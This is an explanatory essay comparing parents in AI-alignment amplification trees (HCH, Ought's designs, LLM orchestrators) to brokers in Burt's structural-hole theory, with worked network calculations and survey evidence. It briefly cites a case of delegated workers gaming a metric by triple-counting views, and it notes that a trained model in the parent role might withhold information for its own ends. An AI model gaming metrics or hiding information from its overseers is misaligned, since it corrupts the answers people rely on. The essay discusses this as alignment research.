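# Structural holes and brokerage in amplification trees, where the parent is the only link between subtasks

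## What are amplification trees and structural holes?

An amplification tree is a way to answer a hard question through many short pieces of work. One worker splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a new worker, and combines their answers. The new workers may split their own questions in the same way, forming a tree with the original question at the top. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, began developing the idea around 2016 to get trustworthy answers to questions that no single person could answer or check.

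In sociology, a structural hole is a missing connection between two people or groups who could each use what the other knows, and a broker is someone who connects them. Amplification trees have many structural holes because workers who answer parts of the same question usually cannot talk to each other, so one worker's findings reach the others only if the worker who set the questions passes them on.

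### How the tree works

The worker who asks a subquestion is the *parent*, the worker who answers it is the *child*, and the children of one parent are *siblings*. Every worker has a *bounded context*, a fixed limit on how much text or time they can use. Ought, a non-profit that worked on dividing up cognitive tasks, surveyed designs in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where the limit is fifteen minutes.

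Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a supplier delivered on time. The evidence is in a long contract, a year of emails between the two firms, and a warehouse log. The parent cannot read all three in fifteen minutes, so she gives one to each of three children. She asks the contract child what delivery date the contract sets, the email child whether the firms agreed on a new date, and the log child when the goods arrived. The contract child answers 1 March, the email child reports no new date in the emails, and the log child answers 14 March. The parent concludes that the supplier was thirteen days late.

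She is wrong. In one email the buyer told the supplier to "go with Schedule B", a contract annex with a fallback timetable that allows delivery until 20 March. The email child found no date in the phrase and left it out. The contract child read the annex, saw no sign that anyone had used it, and reported the main date. Each gave a reasonable answer to her own question. A minute's conversation would have settled the matter, but they cannot talk to each other in the tree.

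Ought builds up to the tree from simpler arrangements. H(x) is the answer that one worker gives to task x in fifteen minutes, and f(x, n) is the output of a system that may call on workers at most n times. In the simplest case, one worker makes one attempt, so f(x, n) = H(x). Workers can also take turns, each receiving the question, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. With three calls, f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where "init" is the starting text. In a tree, every worker can call on further workers, up to a limit of n calls for the whole system. This is written f(x, n) = H(x, Hₙ), where Hₙ stands for the right to make those calls. A parent who asks a subquestion also decides how many of her remaining calls the child may use.

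A parent who waits for children to answer gains extra time to think, which breaks the fifteen-minute limit. Ought's preferred fix is to end a worker's turn at each subquestion and have a new worker continue from the written notes once the answer arrives. The parent is then several people working one after another from the same notes, and anything that nobody wrote down is lost.

### What the tree is for

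Developers train a machine-learning system against some signal of how well it is doing, but for many real tasks nobody can write down a good signal. An easier stand-in for the true objective can produce a system that performs badly or pursues the wrong thing. People can supply the signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it, until the task gets too complicated for a person to judge directly. For such tasks, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes Iterated Amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. Roughly, a person who can consult several copies of the current model answers questions that neither could answer alone. A new model learns to give those answers by itself, and copies of it serve as the consultants in the next round, so each round in effect adds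 a layer to the tree. The 2018 experiments used algorithmic tasks, so they are evidence that the training procedure can work, but they don't show whether people can split up messy questions about the world.

The hope is that if each step is small enough for a careful person to do well, the whole tree will be about as trustworthy as that person, but this isn't obvious. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), a summary of Paul Christiano's views that Christiano broadly endorsed, describes a way it could fail. The people in charge want to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of workers proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group, not knowing what the views are for, meets that subgoal by counting every view three times. Zhu treats keeping a tree of well-meaning workers well-meaning as a whole as an open problem.

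### HCH, weak and strong

The idealised tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in 2016) describes a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Alignment researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one model of a good answer is what a human would say with more thought and resources, and that copies who can take subquestions are a specific way of supplying them. Christiano thought HCH was the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target for approximations, such as a model that predicts what a person would say after consulting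 that same model.

Vaniver, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tower of Hughs grows forever and nobody does any work, so he should answer what he can and split up the rest. Vaniver also noticed that messages travel mainly up and down the tree, when a parent creates a child and when the child reports back, so different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Another reader asked what a finite tree could do with ten levels, ten subquestions per worker and a day for each worker, which comes to about 1.1 billion workers. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers (references that a worker can pass on without reading what they refer to), but acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. The reader was less optimistic too, because a day isn't enough even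 to get fluent in calculus.

In the basic version, which people often call weak HCH, a child answers once and is gone. *Strong HCH* lets the parent keep talking. In Ought's account each reply comes with a reference to the child in her new state, and the parent can send a follow-up message to that state, or go back and send a different message to an earlier one. She can also include the reference in a question to somebody else. In the delivery example she could return to the contract child and ask what Schedule B is, without paying for a new worker to read the contract from the beginning. (She would still need to have heard of Schedule B.)

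Zhu describes strong HCH more loosely than Ought does, as a tree whose workers can message each other directly and write to a shared memory. Under that description, siblings can confer, so the parent is no longer their only link. Under Ought's description, a sibling can reach another only through a reference that the parent chose to give it.

### Why answers return only to the parent

The parent is the only link between subtasks because each child sees only her own question and whatever comes with it, and her answer returns only to the parent. The child does not know what her siblings are working on or how the parent plans to use her answer. She also does not know the original question unless somebody tells her.

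Ought explains its reason for the rule in a passage recommending functional data structures, which are never altered in place. Anyone who wants a change makes a new version. The instruction to a worker then fits in one sentence: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Her job would be less clear if she could alter something that distant parts of the tree rely on without the change passing through her parent.

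If the three children shared a notebook, the contract child might write in it that the annexes don't matter, which is reasonable for its own question. The email child might read that and drop Schedule B, and the parent would never learn why. To write responsibly, the contract child would have to guess how every other child might use its note. Under the parent-only rule, it has to think about only one reader, the parent.

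This is a good argument about how to give clear instructions, but it isn't evidence that isolated siblings produce better answers than siblings who confer, and Ought offers none. On the same page, Ought worries that isolation could make the tree fail even when every worker acts sensibly on what she sees, because nobody sees the whole.

### Structural holes and brokers

Sociologists studied people in the parent's position long before anyone drew amplification trees. In early 1900s Germany, Georg Simmel argued that a group of three differs in kind from a pair because a third party can come between the other two. The third party may reconcile them, profit from their disagreement (Simmel's *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices"), or deliberately keep them divided.

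Mark Granovetter looked at this position in terms of information in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). A person's close friends probably know each other, so they tend to pass on what the whole circle has already heard. News from elsewhere, such as a job opening, is more likely to come through an acquaintance, because most bridges between circles are weak ties.

In his 1992 book *Structural Holes*, the sociologist Ronald Burt argues that a tie is valuable if it crosses a gap that other ties do not, whatever its strength. A structural hole is the gap between two non-redundant contacts, meaning that each gives access to something the other does not. Someone who connects the two gets information from both sides and some control over what passes between them.

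In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) argues that holes in the flow of information arise because people focus on activities inside their own group, which makes opinion and information more alike within groups than between them. He compares Robert and James, who each have seven contacts. James's contacts all belong to one group and have dense ties with one another, so he is well placed to integrate the work of people who have much in common. Robert's contacts come from three groups and have no ties with one another, so he hears more varied information, hears it earlier, and gets practice in translating between groups. Burt ranks what a broker can do from least to most ambitious, which is to make each side aware of the other's interests and difficulties, carry a good practice across, draw an analogy between groups that seem irrelevant to each other, or combine elements of both into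 something new.

The parent in an amplification tree has the same position as Robert. Its children have no ties to one another because the tree's designer ruled them out, whereas holes in a company appear because people are busy with their own affairs. There is a hole between every pair of siblings, so a parent with k children has k(k − 1)/2 holes around it, which is three for three children and forty-five for ten. Network researchers measure positions like this with indices such as network constraint, Burt's index of how far a person's contacts are tied to one another, and betweenness, the share of pairs of other people whose shortest path runs through that person.

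Burt cautions that one can find structural holes in almost any task, depending on point of view, and the caution applies here. A gap between siblings matters only if one could use what the other knows. The log child in the example could work alone, since nothing in the other documents would have changed the date she reported, but the contract child and the email child each held half of one fact. A parent often cannot tell in advance whether two children will need each other's information, because finding that out is part of the children's task.

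### Orchestrators and subagents

Much of the recent evidence about parents comes from software. Many AI systems now consist of an *orchestrator*, a language model that splits up a task, and *subagents*, separate sessions of the same or another model that do the parts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a standard arrangement.

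Systems of subagents closely resemble amplification trees in some respects. The parent gives each subagent a written brief. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator must supply an instruction and choose a model, and it may add background from earlier attempts and a set of tools. The subagents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to put physics mathematics into machine-checkable form, have no access to the orchestrator's conversation. Usually, the parent receives only the result. In *LCM* (2026), for example, a subagent's intermediate steps stay private and only its final answer returns to the parent. Subagents can often call their own subagents, as in *Orchestral AI* (2026), though the trees may be shallow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows three layers of nesting and by default twenty subagents at once, according to the *Claude Code Complete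 User Handbook* (2026).

*LCM* guards against Vaniver's endless tower by requiring a subagent that delegates further to state which part of the work it is keeping. The system rejects the call if it would hand over everything. Some orchestrators also come close to strong HCH. The standing instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, favour resuming an earlier subagent that already holds the relevant context. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the orchestrator can return to an earlier subagent's exact context and continue from there. Ought could not do this with people, because nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume it twice, so it used new workers who read the old notes.

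Designers of these systems, though, isolate subagents largely to keep the orchestrator's own context clear, not to imitate a human's judgement or to make an answer trustworthy step by step. *SemaClaw* (2026) lists as a benefit that this context need not grow in proportion to the task's complexity. A language model can also take in far more text at once than a person reads in fifteen minutes, so the contract, the emails and the log might all fit into one context, which would make a tree unnecessary.

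One sibling can also affect another through a shared file without any message to the parent, which is the situation Ought wanted to avoid. Some subagents in the tensor-network project edit the project's files in place, and some start with a memo that an earlier agent left. Under the *MS-Eval* instructions, subagents normally inherit the parent's permissions in the workspace. Members of Claude Code's "agent teams" talk to each other and share a task list, so such a team isn't a tree.

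So some findings about orchestrators apply to amplification trees better than others. A finding about what is lost when a child condenses its work into an answer should transfer fairly well, provided that the subagents shared no files. Estimates of how many children a parent can manage transfer badly, because they depend on the model and its context length, and both have changed quickly. Success on a coding task in which every subagent worked on the same files is weak evidence about trees. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a weak model and a bad structure can produce the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues list information loss between agents alongside the erratic competence of single agents and the shared blind spots of agents that run on similar models. At least the shared blind spots also occur in the ideal tree, since the workers in HCH are all copies of one person.

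## How closely does a parent resemble a broker?

Calculating network constraint and betweenness by hand for a small tree shows how closely a parent's position matches Robert's. The results partly support the comparison and partly undermine it.

### Constraint and betweenness in a small tree

Network constraint starts from how a person divides her time. Let p(i, j) be the share of person i's time that goes to her contact j. Burt's formula is

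C(i) = Σⱼ [ p(i, j) + Σₖ p(i, k) × p(k, j) ]²

where j runs over all of i's contacts and k over the contacts other than j. The first term in the brackets is the time she spends on j directly. The second is the time that reaches j by a detour, because she spends it on k and k spends part of her own time on j. Squaring makes the total large when most of her time ends up with one contact. Burt multiplies the result by 100, so his 100 is a 1 here.

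If a parent at the top of a tree divides her time equally among three children who never talk to one another, there are no detours and each bracket is 1/3. Her constraint is then 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

If the children talk to one another as much as they talk to the parent, each child splits her time equally among three contacts, the parent and two siblings. The parent spends 1/3 of her time directly on each child, and the two indirect paths through the siblings add 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 each. Each bracket is therefore 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, and the parent's constraint is 3 × (5/9)² = 75/81, or about 0.93. Without sibling links, a leaf (a worker with no children) has only her parent to talk to, so her constraint is 1² = 1.

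Betweenness depends on the routes between other people. Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, an encyclopedia of network indices, gives the usual definition:

B(i) = Σ σ(j, k; i) / σ(j, k)

Here σ(j, k) is the number of shortest paths between j and k, and σ(j, k; i) is the number of those that run through i. The sum covers every pair of people other than i. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives a share between 0 and 1.

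Suppose a tree has thirteen workers: a root, her three children, and three leaves under each child. Only one path connects any two workers, so a pair counts as 1 if the root lies between them and 0 if she doesn't. The other twelve workers form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. They fall into three branches of four, and the root lies between two workers exactly when they are in different branches. There are three ways to choose two branches and 4 × 4 pairs for each choice, so the root lies between the workers in 48 pairs. Her betweenness is 48/66, or 0.73.

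For one of the root's children, the other twelve workers are her three leaves and nine workers elsewhere in the tree. She lies between any two of her own leaves (3 pairs) and between each leaf and each of the nine (27 pairs). That makes 30 of the 66 pairs, or 0.45.

| Position | Contacts | Constraint | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Child of the root | 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
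| Leaf | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Who has the best position depends on the index used. The root has the highest betweenness, but her children have lower constraint because each of them has four contacts and she has three. According to Burt (2015), betweenness counts the holes to which a person has exclusive access, while constraint measures how concentrated her connections are in redundant contacts. The branch beyond a contact adds to the root's betweenness but doesn't change her constraint.

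### Brokerage in a tree is total

A tree has only one path between any two workers, so every link is a bridge in the strict sense, meaning that breaking it disconnects part of the tree from the rest. Every worker with two or more contacts is a cut point, so removing her splits the tree.

Holes between people are rarely so complete. Burt asked supply-chain managers at an American electronics company how often the people they discussed their work with also discussed it with one another. They said "often" for 52 percent of the pairs and at least "sometimes" for 80 percent. The company's business units had few direct ties, and much of the contact between them ran through headquarters. Among the 89 most senior people, one person could reach another in 3.2 steps on average. Without the headquarters managers, the average rose to 5.2 steps, but the units could still reach one another. Removing the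 root from the thirteen-worker tree would leave three branches with no route between them.

If a human broker forgets to pass something on, it may still arrive some other way. In the delivery example, the news about Schedule B could only travel through the parent. A parent's omissions are therefore more damaging than a manager's, and the parent is a more complete broker than anyone Burt studied.

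The figure of 48 pairs still overstates what the root does, since both formulas treat a link as permanent and open in both directions. In the basic tree each child answers only once, so if the parent asks all three at the same time, nothing one child finds can reach another, and she can only combine their answers. If she asks them in turn, she can tell a later child what an earlier one found, but not the reverse. Information can therefore pass in at most three of the six possible directions between the siblings. Only the root could connect the 48 pairs, and in practice she may connect few of them.

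### What the constraint figures measure

Constraint, as computed by the network analysis package igraph, is higher if a person has fewer contacts, and also if her contacts have stronger ties with one another. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* (Johnson and Sasson, 2026) separates these two effects algebraically. If all ties are equally strong, constraint is one divided by the number of contacts, plus terms that depend on ties among those contacts. In a tree those terms are all zero, so a worker's constraint is exactly one divided by her number of contacts. A root with ten children scores 0.10 and a root with three scores 0.33, although the children cannot talk to one another in either case.

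A root with no structural holes can also score as low as a root that has them. If a root has k children who all talk to one another, the formula simplifies to (2k − 1)²/k³. For three children this gives the 0.93 above, and for eleven it gives 441/1331, or 0.33. A root with three children who never talk to one another also scores 0.33.

According to Johnson and Sasson, an earlier criticism came from Everett and Borgatti, who showed in 2020 that constraint is highest in networks where a person has a "shadow", roughly a contact who is tied to her other contacts much as she is. Many researchers had assumed that it is highest when all of a person's contacts know one another. If one of a root's ten children talks to all nine siblings, who do not talk to each other, the root's constraint is 0.41, against 0.36 if all ten talk freely. It makes some sense that a rival go-between should count against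 a broker, but most people do not read the number this way.

Whether the mixture matters in practice depends on which part varies more. For *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning*, Johnson and Sasson simulated 84,080 networks of between 5 and 400 people and calculated how much each part contributed to the variation in constraint. In networks of more than about 100 people with equally strong ties, the number of contacts alone accounted for roughly 110 percent of the variation. The share can exceed 100 percent because some of the other terms tended to move in the opposite direction and cancelled part of it. They also reanalysed data on American investment banks, where constraint had a correlation of 0.99 with a simpler index built only from the number and evenness of a bank's ties. After they subtracted that index, the remaining part of constraint was associated with a higher market share, the opposite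 of what Burt's theory predicts. They argue that studies relying on constraint have mostly tested something other than the theory, and they take no position on whether the theory is true.

Any result showing that low constraint goes with success may only mean that people with more contacts do better. Two studies that separate network size from position give reason for this caution. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (Hepler, 2025) compared co-authorship networks across 1,938 topics in mathematics and found that, after controlling for network size, researchers in popular topics were more constrained than those in niche ones, contrary to the usual expectation. *Collaboration for the Bioeconomy* (Kreutzer and Taalbi, 2026) found that among innovating Swedish firms, each additional direct partner was associated with more innovations, while brokerage positions had no statistically significant relation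 to them. Neither study is an experiment, and neither concerns anything like a tree.

The comparison between 0.33 and 0.93 is still valid for amplification trees, because the root has three contacts in both cases and only the ties among them change. The 0.93 counts only ties among the parent and her children, as Burt does. If each child also divides her time among three leaves of her own, it falls to 0.59. Comparisons between parents with different numbers of children are not valid, because they reflect how far each parent has divided her question, which can be found by counting her children.

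### Siblings who think alike

Applying the index to a tree raises a deeper problem. Burt's theory treats a missing tie as a sign that two contacts offer different things, since groups that don't talk tend to think differently.

In a tree, the designer prevents siblings from talking to each other, so the lack of ties between them isn't evidence that they have different information. Suppose a parent gives the same contract and the same question to ten copies of one worker. The copies have no ties with one another, so the parent's constraint is 0.10. For a manager, that value would suggest a wide range of sources, but the parent will probably get much the same answer ten times. Vaniver's worry that different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times is about this kind of redundancy, which constraint does not measure.

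Siblings in HCH differ only in their question and the material that comes with it. The contract child and the email child each held half of a fact because they had read different documents, and would have done so even if they were copies of one person. Conclusions about brokers that only require contacts to *know* different things therefore carry over to the parent, provided it splits the material well, but those that require contacts to *think* differently don't. Burt's central claim is of the second kind, because it says that brokers have good ideas as a result of being familiar with several ways of seeing a problem. His managers had been with the company for eighteen years on average, which is long enough to absorb a department's way of thinking. A child that spends fifteen minutes reading a warehouse log doesn't have time to do that.

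The four levels of brokerage apply unevenly to a parent whose children are copies of one worker. The parent can still make one child aware of what another is dealing with, and can still combine two findings into something new. Carrying a good practice from one child to another is less useful if both start with the same practices, though one of them might learn something along the way, such as that the warehouse writes the month before the day. The parent has the least scope for drawing analogies between distant groups. A human broker also has to put one group's ideas into language another can understand. A parent doesn't have to do this, because the copies already share a language, but they also make the same mistakes.

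Subagents need not be copies of one model. An orchestrator can pick a different model for each, as in *AOrchestra*, which restores some of the variety. Two language models may still differ less than two departments do, because Reid and colleagues expect similar models to share blind spots.

### The broker's gain and the tree's answer

Burt measured the broker's own salary, job evaluations and promotion, and whether senior managers thought her ideas valuable. The designer of a tree instead wants the answer at the top to be right. A broker can benefit while other people are harmed. Among the documented returns to brokerage, Burt lists success in organised crime, in fraud, and in the corporate misgovernance at Enron and WorldCom.

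So we learn little about trees from evidence that brokers are paid more. Evidence that they have better ideas is more relevant, because an idea that combines what two groups know is something like a parent's answer. But that evidence still credits one person and leaves out what everyone else could have worked out by talking. Burt also mentions Provan and Milward (1995), who found that mental-health systems with a hierarchical network performed better than those with a dense one. A tree's designer also cares about the performance of the whole system, but organisations that treat patients differ greatly from workers who answer questions, and their hierarchies were surely not as strict as a tree.

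Burt cautions that networks do not act, and that a position is only a context in which somebody might act. This applies to every figure in the table above, because a parent who pastes three answers one after another has the same constraint and betweenness as a parent who notices that "go with Schedule B" and an unused annex belong together.

### Keeping others apart

A human broker may have reasons to leave a structural hole open. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Structural Holes* gives the simplest case, in which three people, A, B and C, trade with one another. If B and C lose touch, A still has two possible partners, while B and C each have only A. A now has an advantage over them and would lose it by reconnecting them. Simmel's "third who rejoices" is in this position.

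Unlike a self-interested broker, a parent in the ideal tree wants a good answer to her question, has nothing to sell, and in HCH is a copy of the people she might exploit. Predictions that rest on the broker's interest in keeping others apart, such as hoarding information or playing one contact off against another, therefore don't apply to her. This conclusion assumes that the worker in the parent's role has the same motives as the ideal parent. That is reasonable for people cooperating on a task, but alignment researchers can't take it for granted in a trained model, because it is part of what they are trying to establish.

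A parent controls information as a broker does, but without the broker's motive to exploit that control. If she leaves Schedule B out of a question because it seemed irrelevant, the child knows as little about it as if she had hidden it. The child can't tell which happened, and can't get the schedule from anyone else. Any result about human brokers that depends only on how much passes through them, and not on what they want, should therefore apply at least as strongly to parents.

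People also keep others apart for reasons other than exploiting them. One program manager told Burt that he didn't want his people even thinking about alternatives, because they would spend two weeks on one, find that the existing solution was 90 percent as good, and put him behind schedule. Similarly, a child in a tree who follows her siblings' work uses up part of her fifteen minutes, and she gains nothing if their subquestions really are independent. Leaving the hole open can therefore be efficient even when the parent has no stake in it.

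### Ties that last for one question

The managers Burt studied had known the people they discussed their work with for eight years on average. Years of contact build trust and a shared shorthand, and Burt cites Reagans and McEvily's finding that complex knowledge moves more easily over strong ties in a dense network. In the basic tree, a tie lasts only from the parent's question to the child's answer.

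Copies of one person don't need eight years to learn each other's vocabulary, and they have no reason to doubt each other's intentions. But they aren't familiar with the case. A manager who has dealt with a supplier for years knows that its contracts have a fallback timetable and whom to ask when a phrase in an email looks odd. The child in the email example knew only what the parent had written down. In Ought's preferred design, a new worker replaces the parent after each subquestion, so the broker starts afresh too.

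Two of the advantages Burt attributes to brokers therefore disappear within a single tree. One is practice in translating between groups, which takes time to acquire (though a language model might acquire something like it in training). The other is hearing things early, which helps only if rivals hear them later. The advantage of breadth remains because it doesn't depend on past experience. A parent whose three children have read three different documents has access to more information than any one of them.

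Strong HCH makes a parent somewhat more like a broker, because she can return to a child and so has a tie that lasts as long as the task. An orchestrator that resumes an earlier subagent has the same kind of tie. The order of questions also matters less, because the parent can take the email child's finding back to a contract child who has already answered. But she still has to recognize that the two children need each other's findings. A manager can learn this about two departments over several years and several mistakes, while a parent has to suspect it from the first answers she gets.

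## What have studies of human brokers found, and who gained?

In 2001 new leaders took over the supply chain of the electronics company Burt studied. They wanted a quick picture of its informal organisation, so he surveyed the 673 managers who ran the supply chain about whom they talked to. He also used the survey to test his claim that people near structural holes have better ideas.

### Collecting networks and ideas

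An online questionnaire asked managers what one thing they would change to improve the company's supply-chain management and whom they had discussed the idea with. It also asked whom they most often discussed supply-chain matters with, and how often the people they named talked to one another. Of the managers asked, 455 (68 percent) completed it. Company records supplied every manager's salary, evaluations, promotions, rank, age and education.

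Burt calculated each manager's network constraint, counting as contacts both the people a manager named and the people who named that manager. Of the 673 supply-chain managers, 193 were not named by any of the others. Burt gave them the maximum score of 1, assuming that each had either a single contact or a closed local circle.

Two senior managers, who each ran one of the company's largest business units, rated the ideas without knowing whose they were. They scored each idea from 1 to 5 by how much value it could generate if well executed, and an idea that a judge refused to rate counted as 0. One judge said he had skipped ideas that were too local, too vague or "too whiny".

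One manager suggested involving supply-chain staff when the company writes its proposals. Engineers tended to write in vendors they already knew, and by the time purchasing staff saw the contract, they could no longer get a better price. This idea scored 4.5, and the manager had a constraint of 0.38. Another idea, that all locations should keep following the agreed processes after training, scored 1.0, and the person who suggested it had a constraint of 0.72.

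### Pay, promotion and the value of ideas

Rank, role, age, education, business unit and location accounted for 78.6 percent of the variation in salary. In the two lowest ranks, constraint was not associated with the remaining variation. Among senior managers, each extra 0.01 of constraint was associated with a salary about $221 lower, and among directors and vice presidents with one about $688 lower. Burt's explanation is that people in higher ranks have more say over what their jobs are, so it matters more whether they can see which projects are worth doing. Similarly, a parent who can split a question however she likes may have more use for a wide view than one with tight instructions from above.

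For the other outcomes, the association held at every rank.

| Outcome | Coefficient on constraint (standard error) | Low constraint | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "outstanding" two years running | −0.014 (0.004) | 32% at 0.10 | 16% on average |
| Promoted or given an above-average raise | −0.022 (0.006) | 68% at 0.10 | 28% at 1.00 |
| Average rating of the idea | −0.694 (0.144) | 2.4 at 0.11–0.45 | 1.5 at 0.72–1.00 |
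| Idea dismissed by both judges | 0.972 (0.281) | 14% at 0.11–0.45 | 43% at 0.72–1.00 |

The coefficients in the first two rows give the change in the log-odds of a better result for each 0.01 of constraint. For the ideas, Burt used the logarithm of constraint, and his estimate implies that halving a manager's constraint goes with a rating about half a point higher on the judges' scale. Rank, age and education had no association with an idea's rating once he took constraint into account. Grades from the company's leadership course, which he had for 114 managers, didn't predict the rating either. Still, constraint and all the control variables together explained only 15 percent of the variation in ratings.

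These results call for caution for two reasons. Both judges were at the top of the company and worried about coordinating its units, so they may have liked some ideas simply because they came from people with contacts in other units. Burt doubts this, because rank stopped mattering once he held constraint constant, but he says only an experiment could settle the question. The judges also rated what an idea might be worth, and nobody tested whether any of the ideas worked. A tree has to meet a stricter standard, since the answer about the supplier's delivery date is either right or wrong.

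Johnson and Sasson's objection that constraint mostly counts contacts applies here too, since directors and vice presidents averaged 12.6 contacts and first-rank managers averaged 3.4. In a footnote, Burt compared managers whose contacts reached into other business units with managers whose contacts spanned groups inside their own unit. The first group should have heard more varied opinions, and they did get better evaluations, but the difference vanished once he controlled for constraint. This makes the objection harder to dismiss, because either the variety inside one unit was already enough, or much of the link between constraint and evaluations came from the number of contacts.

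Burt also found that managers with high constraint were much less likely to offer an idea at all (a coefficient of 2.356, with a standard error of 0.243). Part of this comes from how he built the measure. Managers who skipped the survey named no contacts, so their networks contained only the people who had named them and looked smaller than they were.

### Why position may not be the cause

Burt writes that the association "cannot be causal", since networks do not act. He measured the networks once, between two annual reviews and before the promotions, so the promotions could not have produced the contacts. But able people attract contacts, so talent could have produced both. He says that distinguishing brokerage from general prominence would take data on networks and salaries over time.

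In an amplification tree, the designer decides who sits in the middle, and in HCH the parent is a copy of her own children. If Burt's brokers had better ideas partly because better managers became brokers, that part of the advantage disappears when anyone can be put in the position. The rest is the effect of the position on an average occupant, and we can't tell from his data how large that effect is.

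He also did not sort the 455 ideas by level, so we can't tell which of his four levels of brokerage earned the rewards. The proposal idea looks like the highest level, which is combining what two groups know, because its author had to know both how engineers choose vendors and what purchasing staff can negotiate. A parent could have the same idea if one child had read the proposals, another had read the price lists, and one of them mentioned how early the engineers choose.

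### Headquarters in the parent's place

The managers at headquarters were the people in this company who most resembled a parent. Burt counted 514 ties among the 89 most senior people. Of these, 321 joined people in the same business unit, 178 involved someone at headquarters, and only 15 (3 percent) directly joined people in different units. This is why the paths between people grew so much longer when he removed the headquarters managers. The network is close to a tree with headquarters at the root, except that a tree would have none of those 15 ties.

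Burt didn't count this arrangement as a success. He calls the ties to headquarters "bridges of a kind" but also a continuation of the bureaucratic structure. He sees a company that depends on its chain of command for communication as full of opportunities for managers to coordinate directly across it. Applied to a tree, his recommendation is that siblings talk to each other. The rewards he measured went to people with wider-ranging contacts than others of the same rank, so they aren't rewards for having subordinates.

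Burt's study does not show that headquarters integrated badly, because he did not compare decisions that went through headquarters with decisions that units reached between themselves. The proposal idea suggests that headquarters had missed some savings, but headquarters had other work besides combining what the units knew, whereas a parent's only job is to combine answers.

The managers could also leave their immediate supervisor out of their discussion networks, and 69 percent of them did. A child in a tree cannot do this, because its supervisor, the parent, is its only contact.

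### How much each contact tells the broker

In Burt's theory, brokers hear more varied information. How much they learn also depends on how much information passes along each tie, which Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) call bandwidth and study in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*.

A contact across a structural hole is more likely to know something new, but people usually talk to such contacts less. Aral and Van Alstyne give two reasons. People who spend a lot of time together meet each other's friends, so those who talk often tend to share acquaintances. Close-knit groups also develop cooperative norms that encourage members to keep in touch and help each other. So as a person's network becomes more diverse, its bandwidth tends to fall.

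Suppose an acquaintance in another department tells a manager four things a week, three of them new, while a close colleague tells him twenty things, five of them new. Of what the acquaintance says, 75 percent is new, compared with 25 percent for the colleague, but the colleague gives him more new information each week.

Aral and Van Alstyne tested the argument with the e-mails of an executive recruiting firm, which let them examine what people told one another. Most earlier studies had inferred this from the shape of the network. They found that ties across structural holes can deliver less new information. Such ties are an advantage if the information overlaps little enough, the contacts' knowledge of a topic is shallow enough, and that knowledge refreshes slowly enough. One recruiting firm is limited evidence for a general rule, but the conditions make sense, because it is hard to keep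 up through occasional conversation with a distant contact who knows a great deal or learns something new every day.

The three conditions help to judge the parent's ties in the delivery example. Overlap is small, because each child read a different document. The documents don't change while the tree is working, so nothing needs refreshing. The children differ in the depth of what they know. A tie that carries one short answer is enough for the log child, which knows one relevant date. The same tie is too narrow for the contract child, which has read a long contract with several annexes, because a one-line answer leaves out nearly all of it, including the fallback timetable.

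In a company, diversity and bandwidth trade off because of how people spend their time. In a tree the designer sets them separately, so a parent can receive long answers from children who have never met. Later work on human networks also treats the two as separate. Neal (2024), in *The not-so-forbidden triad*, examined 56 real social networks to find out why Granovetter's prediction about weak ties sometimes fails. In Michigan State University's *Best way to stay in the loop?* (2024), he argues that the theory should have focused on whether a tie is a bridge out of one's own circle, not on whether it is weak. By that standard, every tie in a tree is a bridge, however much information it carries.

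Longer answers would not give a parent everything that close colleagues have, though. Aral and Van Alstyne list five reasons why people learn more from those they talk to often: they are more willing to share, know who knows what, understand each other more easily, notice connections between what each of them knows, and have interests in common. Copies of one person already have most of these advantages, but they don't know what the others have read. The parent didn't know that the contract child had seen an unused annex, so she didn't think to ask about it.

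### Gains for the broker and gains for everyone else

Salary, promotion and high ratings benefit the broker. Ten months after the survey, Burt checked whether the company had gained as well. He gave the new head of supply-chain operations a list of 100 ideas, including all the top-rated ones and all those from senior people, and asked whether the managers behind them had tried to win support for them. Sixteen of the managers had. Most managers had discussed their idea with close colleagues who talked to the same people as they did. The company was paying its brokers for seeing connections between groups, but the groups remained about as separate as before.

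Part of this problem does not arise in a tree, because a parent who sees a connection can write it into her answer without persuading anyone. But the answer goes only upward, so if she works out that Schedule B applies, a worker in another branch who is puzzling over the same contract will not hear about it unless somebody higher up passes it down.

*Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020), the broadest survey of the evidence on who gains, reviewed 170 studies of brokers in working life. With few exceptions, brokers have better pay, better evaluations and faster careers. Results for the people they connect are mixed. Job seekers who go through an intermediary known to both sides are more likely to be hired, and one study found that they are also more productive. Other studies found that brokers take some of the gains at the expense of the people they connect.

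The evidence for groups is less favourable. Kwon and colleagues, citing Bizzi (2013), say that a group may perform worse if many of its members, or its leader, hold brokerage positions. A leader in that position is much like a parent. But the reviewers' explanation is that brokers often seek their own benefit at the group's expense, and the ideal parent has no benefit of her own to seek. The finding would count against trees only if some of the harm came from members missing information they could have given each other, and the review doesn't separate that harm from the harm caused by self-interest.

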